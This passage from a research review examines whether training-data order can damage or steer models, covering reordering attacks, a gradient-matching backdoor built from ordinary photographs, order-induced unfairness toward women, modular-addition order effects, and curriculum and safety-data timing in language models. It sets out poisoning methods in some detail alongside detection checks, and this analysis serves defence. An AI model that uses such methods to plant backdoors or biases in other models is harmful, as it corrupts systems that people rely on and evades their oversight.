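Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the 2021 damage experiments, successful or failed, although the code is public. There also seems to be no tested method for detecting this kind of attack. Li and colleagues suggest auditing the order of the examples and monitoring the activity of the units, but they evaluated neither. The accuracy figures from the 2021 experiments are therefore the main evidence of how visible the damage would be.

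The reshuffled CIFAR-10 models reached only 17 to 23 percent accuracy on their training data. Any developer who looked at the loss in a run like this would see the problem and stop the run.

But training accuracy can also be high when the model is useless. The reshuffled CIFAR-100 models had training accuracies of 96 percent or more, and so did two of the four reshuffled AGNews models. Such values are very unlikely to come from an undisturbed first epoch, so they may have been measured at a later stage than the test accuracies. They could also be high because programs often measure training accuracy batch by batch during training. When similar examples arrive in long stretches, a model that has just adapted to the current stretch will get most of it right, even if it has forgotten everything else. A developer who watched only the training accuracy would think the run was going well.

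The batch-reordering runs with stored data would mislead such a developer too, since their training accuracy was higher than normal. But on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy was 5 points in the normal run and about 20 in the attacked ones. Developers routinely check a model on data it hasn't trained on, so they would see a gap of that size. They might not suspect an attack, though, because a large gap usually means the model has trained for too long or on too little data. On a well-known benchmark they would know what accuracy to expect, but in a new kind of run they might have nothing to compare it with.

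Simple checks on the incoming data should expose many of these attacks. In a random batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, about three belong to any given class, and the chance that all 32 belong to the same class is around 1 in 10³¹. Counting the labels would quickly reveal data sorted by class, and probably also many batches sorted by loss. It would not reveal batch reordering, which leaves the contents of each batch unchanged. Under a low-to-high policy, though, the loss should tend to climb during each epoch and drop back at the start of the next. A developer who plots only one average per epoch would miss this pattern, and the oscillating policies would hide the trend even in a plot of every batch. Training again in a newly drawn random order would be a more direct test, but it requires a second run.

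Visible damage is a limited threat to a behaviour forecast. Suppose a reviewer predicts that a credit model will be accurate and fair, and an attacker wrecks its training. The forecast is wrong, but the developer notices that the model can't tell good borrowers from bad ones, so they don't use it. The attacker has wasted the developer's time and money, but no one relies on the false forecast.

Small losses are harder to dismiss, because a drop of 1 or 2 points can be mistaken for bad luck. An average can also hide a large change in a small group. If 2 percent of the applicants belong to a minority, and the model's accuracy for them falls from 90 to 60 percent, overall accuracy drops by only 0.6 points, less than the loss in the MNIST experiment. The damage experiments measured overall accuracy, and their attackers didn't target a particular group, so the results don't show whether reordering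 alone could cause this kind of harm. To cause it deliberately, an attacker would have to steer the model towards a chosen error while leaving the rest of its performance intact.

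## Can order teach a model something an attacker chose?

The order of training data can teach a small model something an attacker chose. In the best-known case, Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier using only ordinary photographs, but they chose which photographs the model trained on as well as their order. In two later studies, researchers changed only the arrangement of the data. This made a model less fair to women in one study and determined whether a model learned to add in the other.

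### A backdoor from ordinary photographs

In an ordinary backdoor attack, like the one with the red pixel above the tanks, each batch of doctored images has a gradient that pushes the parameters towards linking the trigger with a target class. The training program uses only the gradient to update the model, so any other batch with the same gradient would change the parameters in the same way, whatever its pictures showed.

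Shumailov and colleagues use a method called gradient matching. The attacker makes a doctored batch and computes its gradient, then searches the ordinary data for a batch whose gradient is as close to that as possible. He gives the model the ordinary batch and never the doctored one.

Suppose a model has two parameters and a doctored example has the gradient (1, −1). No ordinary example has this gradient, but one has (3, 0) and another has (−1, −2). Their average is (1, −1), so a batch of these two moves the parameters exactly as the doctored example would.

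An exact match is generally impossible in a real network. VGG16, the image network in the main experiment, has more than ten million parameters, but the gradients of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can span at most 50,000 independent directions. The paper's theoretical argument depends on natural gradients varying in every direction, which can't be true here. In a simple case from an appendix, the second component of every natural gradient is twice the first, so no selection of examples has gradients that average to (1, 1). The attack therefore relies on rough matches that push the model in the attacker's chosen direction over several batches.

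The attacker runs a crude search, drawing 300 random candidates and keeping the one whose gradient has the smallest squared distance from the doctored gradient. He fills up to 30 percent of each attack batch with other ordinary images, because a batch made entirely of chosen images would conflict more with normal learning. He computes the gradients on the model itself if he has access to it, and otherwise on a ResNet-18 surrogate.

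Shumailov and colleagues tried two triggers, a flag-like pattern across the whole image and nine white lines at the top. Each changes about 30 percent of the image. The table gives the percentage of test images with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's class. Random guessing would give 10 percent, and the ± figures are standard deviations over different target classes.

| Training | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
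| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 10.9 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Altered images and labels | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Flag, with access to the model | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
| Flag, surrogate only | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| White lines, with access to the model | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
| White lines, surrogate only | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

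The paper's introduction gives success rates of 91 percent with access to the model and 68 percent without, but these come from different batch sizes. At the batch size where the attacker with access reached 91 percent, the attacker without it reached 56 percent. The white lines barely worked without access.

The flag backdoor would be hard to find with ordinary testing. At a batch size of 32, the model with the 91 percent backdoor classified 78.5 percent of clean test images correctly, compared with 79.6 percent for an unattacked model. Training on altered images lowered clean accuracy further, to 73.3 percent.

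A trigger that covers so much of the picture also gives the attacker an advantage. Shumailov and colleagues say their method controls what the model does when it makes a mistake, on inputs far from the training data. An unattacked model has no settled answer for such inputs, so the attacker has little to overwrite. An attacker with only a surrogate model often caused errors without getting the class he wanted. At a batch size of 32, the model misclassified 79 percent of images with the flag but assigned only 56 percent of them to the attacker's chosen class.

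The same method can change how a model classifies a single image. After ten epochs of normal training, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified one randomly chosen image as the attacker wanted within three to five attack batches. MobileNet took ten batches and VGG16 about fifty. This attack was easier to notice than the flag attack because the models lost up to 10 percent in accuracy.

All of these cases use batch replacement, so they aren't evidence that changing only the order of a fixed set of examples can produce a backdoor.

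The attack may not be far from pure reordering, though. The results table describes ten normal epochs followed by ten attack batches, which is only 320 images at a batch size of 32. (The text describes a longer attack, with up to 20 attack batches per epoch and 80 at the end, but also reports that three to five are usually enough.) An attacker could hold back a few thousand images from the last epoch, build the attack batches from those, and still use each image exactly once. The matches would be worse because there would be fewer images to choose from. The experiment had no such restriction, so it doesn't show whether this version would work.

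This attacker searches for matches during training, which a data designer who hands over a finished file can't do. A match holds only near the parameters at which the attacker found it, so the designer would have to predict the parameters near the end of the run, perhaps by rehearsing the run with the same seed and settings. The attack batches come last in both descriptions, so the success rates don't show whether the backdoor would survive further normal training.

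### Shifting errors between men and women

*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) began as a study of fairness rather than of attacks. Other researchers had noticed that when they trained the same model several times, its overall performance hardly changed but its fairness varied a lot. Ganesh and colleagues wanted to find out which source of randomness was responsible.

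Their main dataset has census records for 195,665 people in California, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, for 300 epochs. They measured fairness with average odds, which is the average of two gaps between women and men. The first gap is in how often the model recognises people who earn more than $50,000, and the second is in how often it wrongly puts lower earners above that line. A score of zero means that the model treats both groups equally in this respect.

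Ganesh and colleagues ran the training 50 times with the same shuffles but different starting parameters, and 50 times with the same starting parameters but different shuffles. When two runs used the same shuffles, their fairness scores rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they shared only the starting parameters, the correlation was 0.04. On two other datasets, one on employment and one on smiling faces, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.92 for shared shuffles and 0.01 for shared starting parameters.

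The small groups cause most of this instability. Women who earn more than $50,000 are the rarest group in the income data, and the model's predictions are least certain for them. After overall accuracy had settled, their predicted class was almost twice as likely to change at least once as that of any other group. A small change to the parameters can flip many of these predictions while average accuracy stays about the same.

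The most recent batches had by far the most influence on a model's fairness score. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models from different runs and epochs and trained them all further on the same sequence of batches. The longer the shared sequence, the closer their fairness scores became. After one shared epoch, or 1,070 batches, the models had nearly the same score.

They took these sequences from another model's training run, using the batches at the end of its fairest and least fair epochs. The other models became fairer when trained on the batches from the fairest epoch and less fair when trained on those from the least fair. So a designer could train their own model, look for an epoch that left it unfair to women, and deliver the data in that order. They wouldn't need to know the starting parameters of the model that would later train on it. The order would come from an ordinary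 shuffle, so the individual batches would look random. However, the designer could only reach levels of unfairness that random shuffles sometimes produce.

To get beyond that range, Ganesh and colleagues built an order in which each batch had a chosen ratio of high-earning to low-earning women, with the other proportions fixed. When one group ran out, they put the remaining examples at the start of the epoch. Every example still appeared exactly once.

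The reordering can be fairly modest. Suppose a third of the women in a dataset are high earners, and the designer wants most of the epoch to contain only one high-earning woman for every three low-earning women. The designer would have to move about a ninth of the data to the front, made up of high-earning women and enough men to keep the balance between the sexes. The remaining eight ninths of the epoch would then underrepresent high-earning women, although the dataset as a whole would be unchanged.

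Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 finished models for one more epoch in orders of this kind. This shifted accuracy from one group to another, with little effect on overall accuracy except at extreme ratios. The one-to-three order made the model less fair than normal training did. It also increased unfairness in models trained with two standard methods for reducing bias, one that gives underrepresented groups more weight and one that penalizes unequal error rates. The penalty limited the damage but didn't prevent it.

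Equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women had the opposite effect, with one epoch improving fairness about as much as the standard methods did. But when the model already gave underrepresented groups more weight, the equal numbers made it unfair to the majority.

This is close to the credit-scoring story from Light Blue Touchpaper, except that the skewed batches have to come last, as the arithmetic for the one-parameter model suggested. If one later epoch can replace a model's fairness score, training on ten rich men and ten poor women at the start of a long run would have had very little lasting effect on this network.

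The effect is just as easy to undo. If the developer trains for one more epoch in random order, that epoch determines the new fairness score. The learning rate probably matters too. Ganesh and colleagues appear to have kept it at 0.001 throughout, and in one run the fairness score was still fluctuating after 3,000 epochs. If the rate fell to nearly zero, someone designing the order would have to put the skewed batches earlier.

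Checking the batches would expose the constructed order. Suppose each batch has 60 women and a third of the women in the dataset are high earners. A random batch would have about 20 high-earning women, give or take four, while the one-to-three order would always have 15. Random batching could easily produce one batch with exactly 15, but it is very unlikely to produce a hundred in a row.

The experiments used small networks on census records and on image features that a larger network had extracted. In these models, training order mainly changed decisions about people whose classification was already uncertain. This is much weaker control than teaching a model to respond to a secret trigger, but it could still decide whether someone gets a loan.

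### Learning to add

In a March 2026 preprint, LeDoux makes the larger claim that the order of the data can carry information that none of the examples contains. The experiment uses addition modulo 9,973, in which the count returns to zero at 9,973, much as a clock starts over at 12. For example, 9,000 plus 2,000 gives 1,027.

LeDoux trained a small two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 300,000 of the about 99.5 million possible pairs of numbers, or 0.3 percent, and tested it on a million others. In the main comparison, four models had the same training pairs, starting parameters and settings, and differed only in the order of the pairs during training.

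| Name | Arrangement | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stride | First numbers in steps of 99 (0, 99, 198 and so on, then 1, 100, 199 and so on), repeated every epoch | 99.5 percent by epoch 487 |
| Fixed-random | One random shuffle, repeated every epoch | 99.5 percent by epoch 659 |
| Random | A new shuffle every epoch | 0.30 percent after 5,000 epochs |
| Target | Sorted by the correct answer, repeated every epoch | 0.01 percent after 5,000 epochs |

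Guessing would be right about 0.01 percent of the time. The freshly shuffled model memorised its training pairs but could correctly add almost no others. Networks on tasks like this sometimes start to generalise long after memorising the data, which researchers call grokking, so this model might have succeeded eventually. The model with sorted answers didn't even learn its training pairs.

The stride model's internal workings also provide evidence. Networks often solve modular addition by representing each number as a position on a repeating wave, then adding the positions. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes between 0 and 9,973, and many sets of frequencies can solve the task.

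The stride model's solution centered on frequency 101. A wave with this frequency repeats every 98.7 numbers, almost exactly the stride of 99, so successive first numbers in the training order fall at nearly the same point on the wave. By the third epoch, 101 was already the strongest frequency in the part of the model that represents the input numbers. It became the strongest with all six seeds LeDoux tried, although each seed also selected a different set of training pairs. In the fixed-random model, the first dominant frequency was 2,205, which is unrelated to 99.

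So someone could have predicted a specific feature of the trained model from the order of the training pairs, but not from the pairs alone. However, that feature is part of how the model calculates, and the stride and fixed-random models both answer nearly every question correctly. The order affected behaviour by determining whether the model learned to add within the time allowed. A forecast that ignored order would still have failed badly, because the same data led to accuracies from 0.01 to 99.5 percent.

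### How much of the gradient comes from order?

LeDoux also reports that about 85 percent of each epoch's cumulative gradient norm depends on order. To measure this, LeDoux saves the model at the start of an epoch, trains it in the actual order and averages the gradients, then returns to the saved model and runs three separately shuffled epochs. LeDoux attributes the average direction of the three shuffled gradients to content, and any part of the actual gradient at right angles to that direction to order.

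The calculation uses squared lengths, so a share of 85 percent means that the order part is about 2.4 times as long as the content part. The share mostly measures how much the gradient differs from one epoch to another, so a larger share does not mean that the model learned more from the order. Fresh shuffling had a share of 87 percent, higher than the 83 and 84 percent of the two orders that worked. LeDoux acknowledges that most of the difference between epochs can be noise, and that in a freshly shuffled run it cancels out over time. Some of it probably comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and has nothing to do with order.

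Order's true share may be smaller than 85 percent, although LeDoux describes that figure as a lower bound because three shuffles give only an imperfect estimate of the content direction. An error in that estimate should normally make it capture less of the content, and the missing part will count as order.

### How far to trust the addition result

LeDoux tested fresh shuffling with only one seed, citing limited funds and earlier research in which such models also generalised late. The two successful orders got six seeds each. All six fixed-random models learned to add within 700 epochs, as did five of the six stride models, while the other stalled at 20 to 25 percent. Fresh shuffling is plausibly much slower, but one run can't show how much slower it usually is.

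The advantage was also far smaller when the model had more data. On addition modulo 97, models trained on 26.5 percent of all pairs learned to add under both fixed orders and under fresh shuffling. Averaged over five seeds, the fixed-random order took 230 epochs and fresh shuffling took 253, a saving of 9 percent. With weaker weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters during training, they took 1,206 and 1,776 epochs, a saving of 32 percent. In the larger problem, the examples are so sparse that order seems to have determined whether models learned within 5,000 epochs.

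Another problem is that a fixed order also fixes which pairs are in the same batch. LeDoux treats grouping and sequence together and leaves separating them to future work. But a stride batch of 256 pairs contains only eight or nine different first numbers, spaced 99 apart, all at nearly the same point on the wave with frequency 101. The model could have learned this frequency from the contents of the batches, even if their sequence had no effect. Keeping the same batches but shuffling their sequence every epoch would test this. The 2021 damage experiments had a similar problem, because replaying stored batches changed more than their order.

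This also affects how easily an auditor could detect the method. LeDoux argues that no inspection of the examples would reveal such an order and that each batch would look normal. Batches in the stride order would not look normal, because anyone who read one would find first numbers in steps of 99. The fixed-random order would be much harder to notice, but its designer would have no simple way to choose which frequency the model learned.

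The result depends on repetition. The stride model went through the same sequence 487 times, so small pushes in the same direction had time to add up. The experiment doesn't show what an order can do in one pass. It also doesn't show whether frequency 101 would stay dominant if the developer later switched to fresh shuffling, because LeDoux stopped each successful run when it reached 99.5 percent.

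The result may also depend on the task. In modular addition, almost any fixed order happens to favour some frequency that is useful for the solution. LeDoux gives this as the reason an arbitrary shuffle worked nearly as well as a designed one, and notes that other tasks may not have this property. A fixed random order might not help a model that has to recognise tanks or assess loan applications.

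LeDoux has published the code, seeds and model weights, and estimates that the main results take less than 36 hours on a single graphics processor, so others can check the experiment without much computing. The most useful additions would be more runs with fresh shuffles and a test that separates the effect of grouping from the effect of sequence.

LeDoux also concludes that AI systems that prepare training data for other models might come to favour effective training orders if developers reward them for those models' results. No person or system would need to plan this, so it could happen even when the data designer has no bad intentions. The experiment included no such system, so this remains a conjecture.

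### What a data designer could use

A designer who delivers a fixed dataset in a proposed order needs a method that works by reordering the data, can be planned before training, and has an effect that lasts until training ends. The three studies differ on all of these points.

| Study | Uses each example once per epoch? | Planned before the run? | Present at the end of training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
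| Shumailov and colleagues, backdoor | No, the attacker selects and can repeat images | No, he searches during training | Yes, but the attack batches come last |
| Ganesh and colleagues, group accuracy | Yes | Yes, using only sex and income labels | Yes, if the chosen order comes last |
| LeDoux, modular addition | Yes, but with grouping and sequence both fixed | Yes | Yes, with the same order in every epoch |

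The income experiment comes closest to the forecasting problem. The designer of the order needs to control only the last epoch, without access to the target model or knowledge of its seed. A forecast that ignores data order would be the same for the fairer model and the less fair one.

In all three cases, the chosen batches or order continue until training stops. None of these experiments shows that a chosen behaviour taught early on survives a long period of normal training. The single bad epoch in the 2021 experiment caused a general loss of accuracy that was still visible 90 epochs later, but the attacker had not chosen which mistakes the model would make.

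## How much does order matter for large language models?

When researchers sorted a language model's training text instead of shuffling it, average performance usually changed by only a few percent, and in one long experiment the difference shrank as the models grew. Moving a whole category of data to another part of training can have a larger effect, and developers already do this on purpose. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an attack that steered a large language model through data order alone.

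### What differs from the image experiments

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, usually takes a single pass through most of the text. The 2021 attack would fail in a single pass, because the attacker copied the data during the first epoch and did the damage in later ones. An attacker would have to know the data in advance, as a data designer does. A single pass also rules out the repetition in LeDoux's addition experiment, where the model went through the same sequence 487 times.

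The batches are much larger too. Pythia, a family of open models that researchers often use to study training, has 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens in each batch. In random batches, the average loss varies only a thirty-second as much between batches as between single sequences, so an attacker who reorders them has even less variation to exploit than on CIFAR-10. A full Pythia run has 143,000 updates, slightly fewer than the CIFAR-10 run, so the extra data goes into bigger batches rather than more updates.

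Developers also lower the learning rate during training, often to a small fraction of its peak, which reduces the advantage of data that comes last.

Developers run the stages of training in a deliberate order and don't normally shuffle them together. Pretraining is often followed by mid-training, a shorter stage with more mathematics, code and other selected material. Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations and train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for the good ones. In reinforcement learning, developers can choose the order of the tasks but can't fix all the training data beforehand, because that data includes the model's answers.

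### How much do ordinary runs differ?

Any effect of a special training order has to stand out from the differences between ordinary runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured these differences with fifty Pythia runs, using ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run used the same settings and the same 300-billion-token collection of English documents, the Pile.

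At each model size, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was nearly the same for all seeds, except in two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters. Those two runs had sudden jumps in their loss and ended up clearly worse than the rest.

The individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared them using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when answers match only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they are identical. Between models that differed only in their seed, kappa settled at about 0.5. If a question has four equally popular options, two models will agree 25 percent of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree about 62 percent of the time. A forecast that ignored training order would therefore usually have been right about a model's average score, but much less reliable about its answer to a particular question.

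It is unclear how much of this disagreement comes from order, because each seed also changed the starting parameters and how the program packed documents into sequences. In the small income models that Ganesh and colleagues studied, the shuffles caused nearly all of the variation in fairness, but that may not be true of language models.

The two bad runs also show that failures are hard to forecast, even with access to the run. Their weights began to look unusual before their scores fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates to predict final scores reliably from statistics of the weights, by which point a developer has paid for more than four fifths of the training.

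Scores on gender bias tests also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues think this is more because the tests are small and unreliable than because the models really differ. If so, checking whether a certain training order had made a language model sexist would require a better test.

### Sorting the same text

A curriculum can look very effective partway through training but make little difference by the end. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models, mostly with 0.5 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of web text. In their cleanest test, every model trained on the same documents, either shuffled or sorted from easy to hard by one of six scores, such as length or vocabulary variety. Five of the six sorted models were ahead of the shuffled model for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, but the gap then narrowed, and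 most finished level with it or slightly above.

A sorted model's early lead could come from the order of its training text or from the text itself, since halfway through the run it has trained only on the easier documents. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues took three settings that peaked early, collected the text each model had used up to its peak, shuffled it and trained new models on it. These did better than the ordinary shuffled baseline but worse than the models that had used the same text in order. So the easier text explains part of the early lead, and its order explains the rest.

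The paper's headline claim is that curricula reach the baseline's performance in 18 to 45 percent fewer steps. The 45 percent figure is for reaching 99.5 percent of the baseline's best score, in an experiment where the curriculum could also change which documents were sampled. With a fixed set of documents, the two best orders saved 18 and 28 percent of the steps.

Training on sorted text first and shuffled text afterwards gave a more surprising result. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 10 billion sorted tokens, then on 10 billion new tokens in random order, and gave the baseline the same new tokens. The model that started with text sorted by vocabulary ended up 2.6 percent ahead of the baseline. Their better-known figure of 3.5 percent comes from continuing from the sorted model's best checkpoint, which skips the hardest documents and so changes the data. A longer version with 100 billion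 tokens gave about 3.1 percent. This is some evidence that early order can have a lasting effect on a language model, at least on its general ability, but it doesn't show that a particular behaviour would last.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained Pythia models for much longer, on 300 billion tokens in a single pass. They either shuffled the sequences or sorted them by word frequency, by variety of verbs, or by the age at which people usually learn the words. Every order used the same sequences.

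Order mattered most in the smallest models. In models of up to 160 million parameters, the loss of the shuffled runs began to rise again late in training, and the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions, relied on fewer and fewer directions. The sorted runs mostly avoided this. The difference had nearly disappeared at 410 million parameters. It was also small at 1 billion, though Elgaar and Amiri could test only one sorted order and one shuffled one at that size. In runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens, the orders looked alike even in the small models, so a shorter experiment would have missed the effect.

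They also reversed one of the orders in a small model, starting with the most varied verbs instead of the least varied. This removed much of the accuracy gain, which suggests that the benefit didn't come only from grouping similar text. But the reversed order still prevented much of the damage to the output layer, so grouping may have helped too.

Some skills changed far more than the averages did. On a test of English grammar, ordering by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 points on average across five model sizes, although the 410-million-parameter model did not improve. Ordering by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. The test covers dozens of grammatical patterns, and most model sizes had only one run per order, so a few large differences could be chance. Still, effects like these would matter to someone designing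 an order to weaken one skill, and a forecast of average accuracy would not reveal them.

It is also hard to know which property of the order caused these results. Sorting by word frequency moved much of the computer code and technical discussion to the start and much of the general web text to the end. Elgaar and Amiri therefore attribute their results to the whole ordering rather than to word frequency or verb variety itself.

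The largest published gains come from models trained on very little data. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 100 million parameters on up to ten passes over 10 million words. They first trained a surrogate model in random order, much as the 2021 attacker did, but to help the final model. They then scored each document by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient of the others, and used the scores to order the text for a new model.

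The best arrangements beat random order by 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa, which learns by filling in missing words, and by 4.62 points for Llama, which predicts the next token. The RoBERTa figure reflects data selection as well as order, because it comes from a variant that dropped the least influential half of the documents in every epoch and repeated the others to keep the total number of words the same. One arrangement that used all the documents in each epoch raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 46.6 to 55.3 percent on the same dataset. That arrangement improved Llama by only 1.3 points.

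The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the curricula, because the shuffled models were weak. Nearly every arrangement improved RoBERTa, including some that were opposites of each other. On the dataset behind the 4.62-point gain, the shuffled Llama model's loss on held-out text was higher at the end of training than at the beginning. Schoenegger and colleagues trained one model per condition, and neither rising nor falling influence was consistently better. They suggest that the gains may come from putting similar examples in the same batch, which would fit the image experiments, where grouping mattered more than sequence.

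### The same order can help or hurt

Results from different curriculum studies may conflict partly because the learning rate changes the effect of order. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of text, sorted from lowest to highest quality. At a constant learning rate, this order clearly beat shuffling. When the rate fell as usual, to 1/300 of its peak, most of the advantage disappeared, because the best text arrived when the training updates were smallest.

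Luo and colleagues recovered some of the benefit by letting the learning rate fall only moderately and averaging the weights of the last few saved models. With both changes, training in sorted order gave scores 1.64 percent higher on standard benchmarks than training on shuffled text with a normal schedule. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the schedule and the averaging also changed. The finding also raises a doubt about the gains in *Beyond Random Sampling*, because Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, which developers of large models rarely do.

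The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in four runs, with and without extra curated text in the last 10 percent of training. The extra text helped when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then dropped, but slightly lowered the score when the rate fell gradually throughout the run.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) provides a cleaner test, with more than 250 runs. In the main experiments, the researchers took a model with 630 million parameters, already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, and trained it on another 21 billion tokens. Between 10 and 48 percent of the new tokens were mathematical text. They compared saving all the mathematics for the end with starting it earlier and mixing it with web text. The schedules used the same amount of each kind of text and differed only in timing.

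Mixing gave the lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this period, but saving the mathematics for the end was better when the rate stayed constant. The same reversal occurred with all three amounts of mathematics and in a 3-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The best results came from holding the rate high after the mathematics began and lowering it only near the end. In a simplified mathematical model, the researchers also showed that saving all the special data for the end is optimal at a constant rate but can stop being optimal when the rate falls steeply enough.

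A reviewer who knew the data and both proposed orders, but not the learning-rate schedule, could therefore predict the wrong winner.

Data from slightly before the end of training can have more influence than data at the very end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) tested finished language models on the batches they had trained on. When the learning rate had fallen linearly to zero, the loss was lowest on batches slightly before the end. The one-parameter example behaved the same way under a steadily falling rate.

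*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) uses this observation to plan where in a run to place high-quality data. A re-evaluation curve plots the finished model's loss on each training batch against the batch's position in the run. The researchers trained several models, placing the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run each time, and got the best result when the data came where the curve was lowest. When the learning rate drops in sudden steps, the lowest point can be well before the end of the run. The researchers also found a way to predict the curve before training, and applied the method to a 3.9-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens.

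The prediction depends mainly on how quickly the optimiser's earlier updates fade. With AdamW, weight decay shrinks each parameter at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.1, so each step shrank the parameters by 0.002 percent. At that rate, an update would shrink by half after about 35,000 further steps, but their run of 10 billion tokens had only about 9,200. By this measure, the first documents still counted 83 percent as much as the last ones. This may be one reason their sorted and shuffled models ended up so close, although later gradients can also make a model forget earlier text by counteracting what it learned.

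A data designer without access to the training run could use the same method to place chosen documents where they will have the most influence. The designer would need to know the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, which developers often publish or the designer may have recommended. The method predicts how strongly the documents will affect the model, but not how they will change its behavior.

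### When to introduce safety data

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether timing affects a model's safety as well as its ability. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their safety material included harmful web passages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In some runs they also inserted a special marker into harmful text so the model would learn to associate the two.

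They introduced this material at the start of pretraining, after 20 or 60 percent of it, or never. Until then, the model trained only on text that a filter had classified as safe. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with.

With ordinary text generation, the models that started getting the safety material 20 or 60 percent of the way through pretraining were the safest, and the one that never got it was the least safe. The differences were clearest after Sam and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which is harmless in itself but can weaken a model's tendency to refuse. After this fine-tuning, the model that started getting the material at 20 percent had the lowest attack success rate.

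The best timing was different with SafeBeam, a safer way of generating text. SafeBeam extends ten possible answers at once and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the harmful-text marker. After the mathematics fine-tuning, it worked best in the model trained with the markers from the beginning. But when the attacker added an optimised string of characters to each request, SafeBeam was more robust in the models with the 20 and 60 percent starts. Without SafeBeam, timing made no noticeable difference to that attack.

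A forecast of these models' safety therefore has to account for when the safety material appears in training and how people will generate text with the finished model. Ordinary ability tests would have revealed little about the differences in safety, because all four models had an average accuracy between 35.6 and 37.2 percent on seven benchmarks.

The experiment doesn't isolate timing, because an earlier start also means more safety material. If the material is added at a steady rate, the model that starts getting it 20 percent of the way through training gets 80 percent as much as the model that has it from the beginning, and the model that starts at 60 percent gets 40 percent as much. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more material did not consistently make the models safer. That isn't conclusive, because a moderate amount might work better than a large one. A better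 test would give every model the same safety documents and vary only their timing, as the mathematics experiment did.

The number of pretraining runs is another weakness. The error ranges on the attack success rates appear to come from generating answers several times with the same model, not from repeating the pretraining. Two of the ten largest models in *PolyPythias* turned out badly for no obvious reason, so some of the apparent timing effects could be ordinary differences between runs.

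### Has anyone attacked a language model this way?

The closest published experiments fall well short of an attack on a realistic model. Sweeney's predictions for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model became much less reliable within fifty steps, and LeDoux's addition experiment used a two-layer network.

The small gains from curricula are limited evidence that an attack would fail, because researchers sorted text by general properties, such as readability or quality, and measured average performance. An attacker would choose the order for its effect on one behaviour and would not need to change the average. But developers have good reason to look for orders that make a strong difference, and hundreds of runs have produced improvements of a few percent. If it were easy to control a large model by sorting its text, someone would probably have found larger effects by accident.

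None of the curriculum and timing experiments described here varied the order within fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Ordering attacks may be easier on fine-tuning than on pretraining, because the datasets are much smaller, training may go through them several times, and less training follows. Sweeney has shown that different shuffles of the same fine-tuning data lead to measurably different weights. It is an open question whether someone could use this to produce a chosen behaviour.

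### Do order effects disappear at scale?

The results from Pythia are the best evidence that order matters less as models grow. The benefit of sorting nearly vanished between 160 million and 410 million parameters, and today's leading models are far larger. Larger batches also differ less from one another, so an attacker can do less by reordering them. If these trends continue, the order of documents in a large pretraining run may have almost no effect on average performance.

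However, sorting helped the small models largely by preventing a failure in which the output layer is too narrow for the predictions it has to make. Larger models have less of this problem, so sorting has less to fix. We can therefore infer little from the sorting results about whether some other order could change a large model's behaviour. Average accuracy also varies less between ordinary runs than any other measure, so an experiment that measures only average accuracy could miss changes in particular answers or skills.

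The effects of timing a whole category of data show no such decline so far. Whether mathematics came early or late mattered in the 3-billion-parameter model, and better data placement improved results for a model with 3.9 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. Developers' use of mid-training also suggests that the position of their best data matters. A reviewer can usually see the training stages, unlike a hidden order within a stage, but a data designer can still use them to control timing even when the program shuffles everything inside each one.

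For a developer who is thinking of requiring random order within each stage, the main cost is whatever a good curriculum would have added.

| Experiment | Parameters | Gain over shuffled text | Did anything besides the order change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, sorted text followed by shuffled text | 0.5 billion | 2.6 percent | No |
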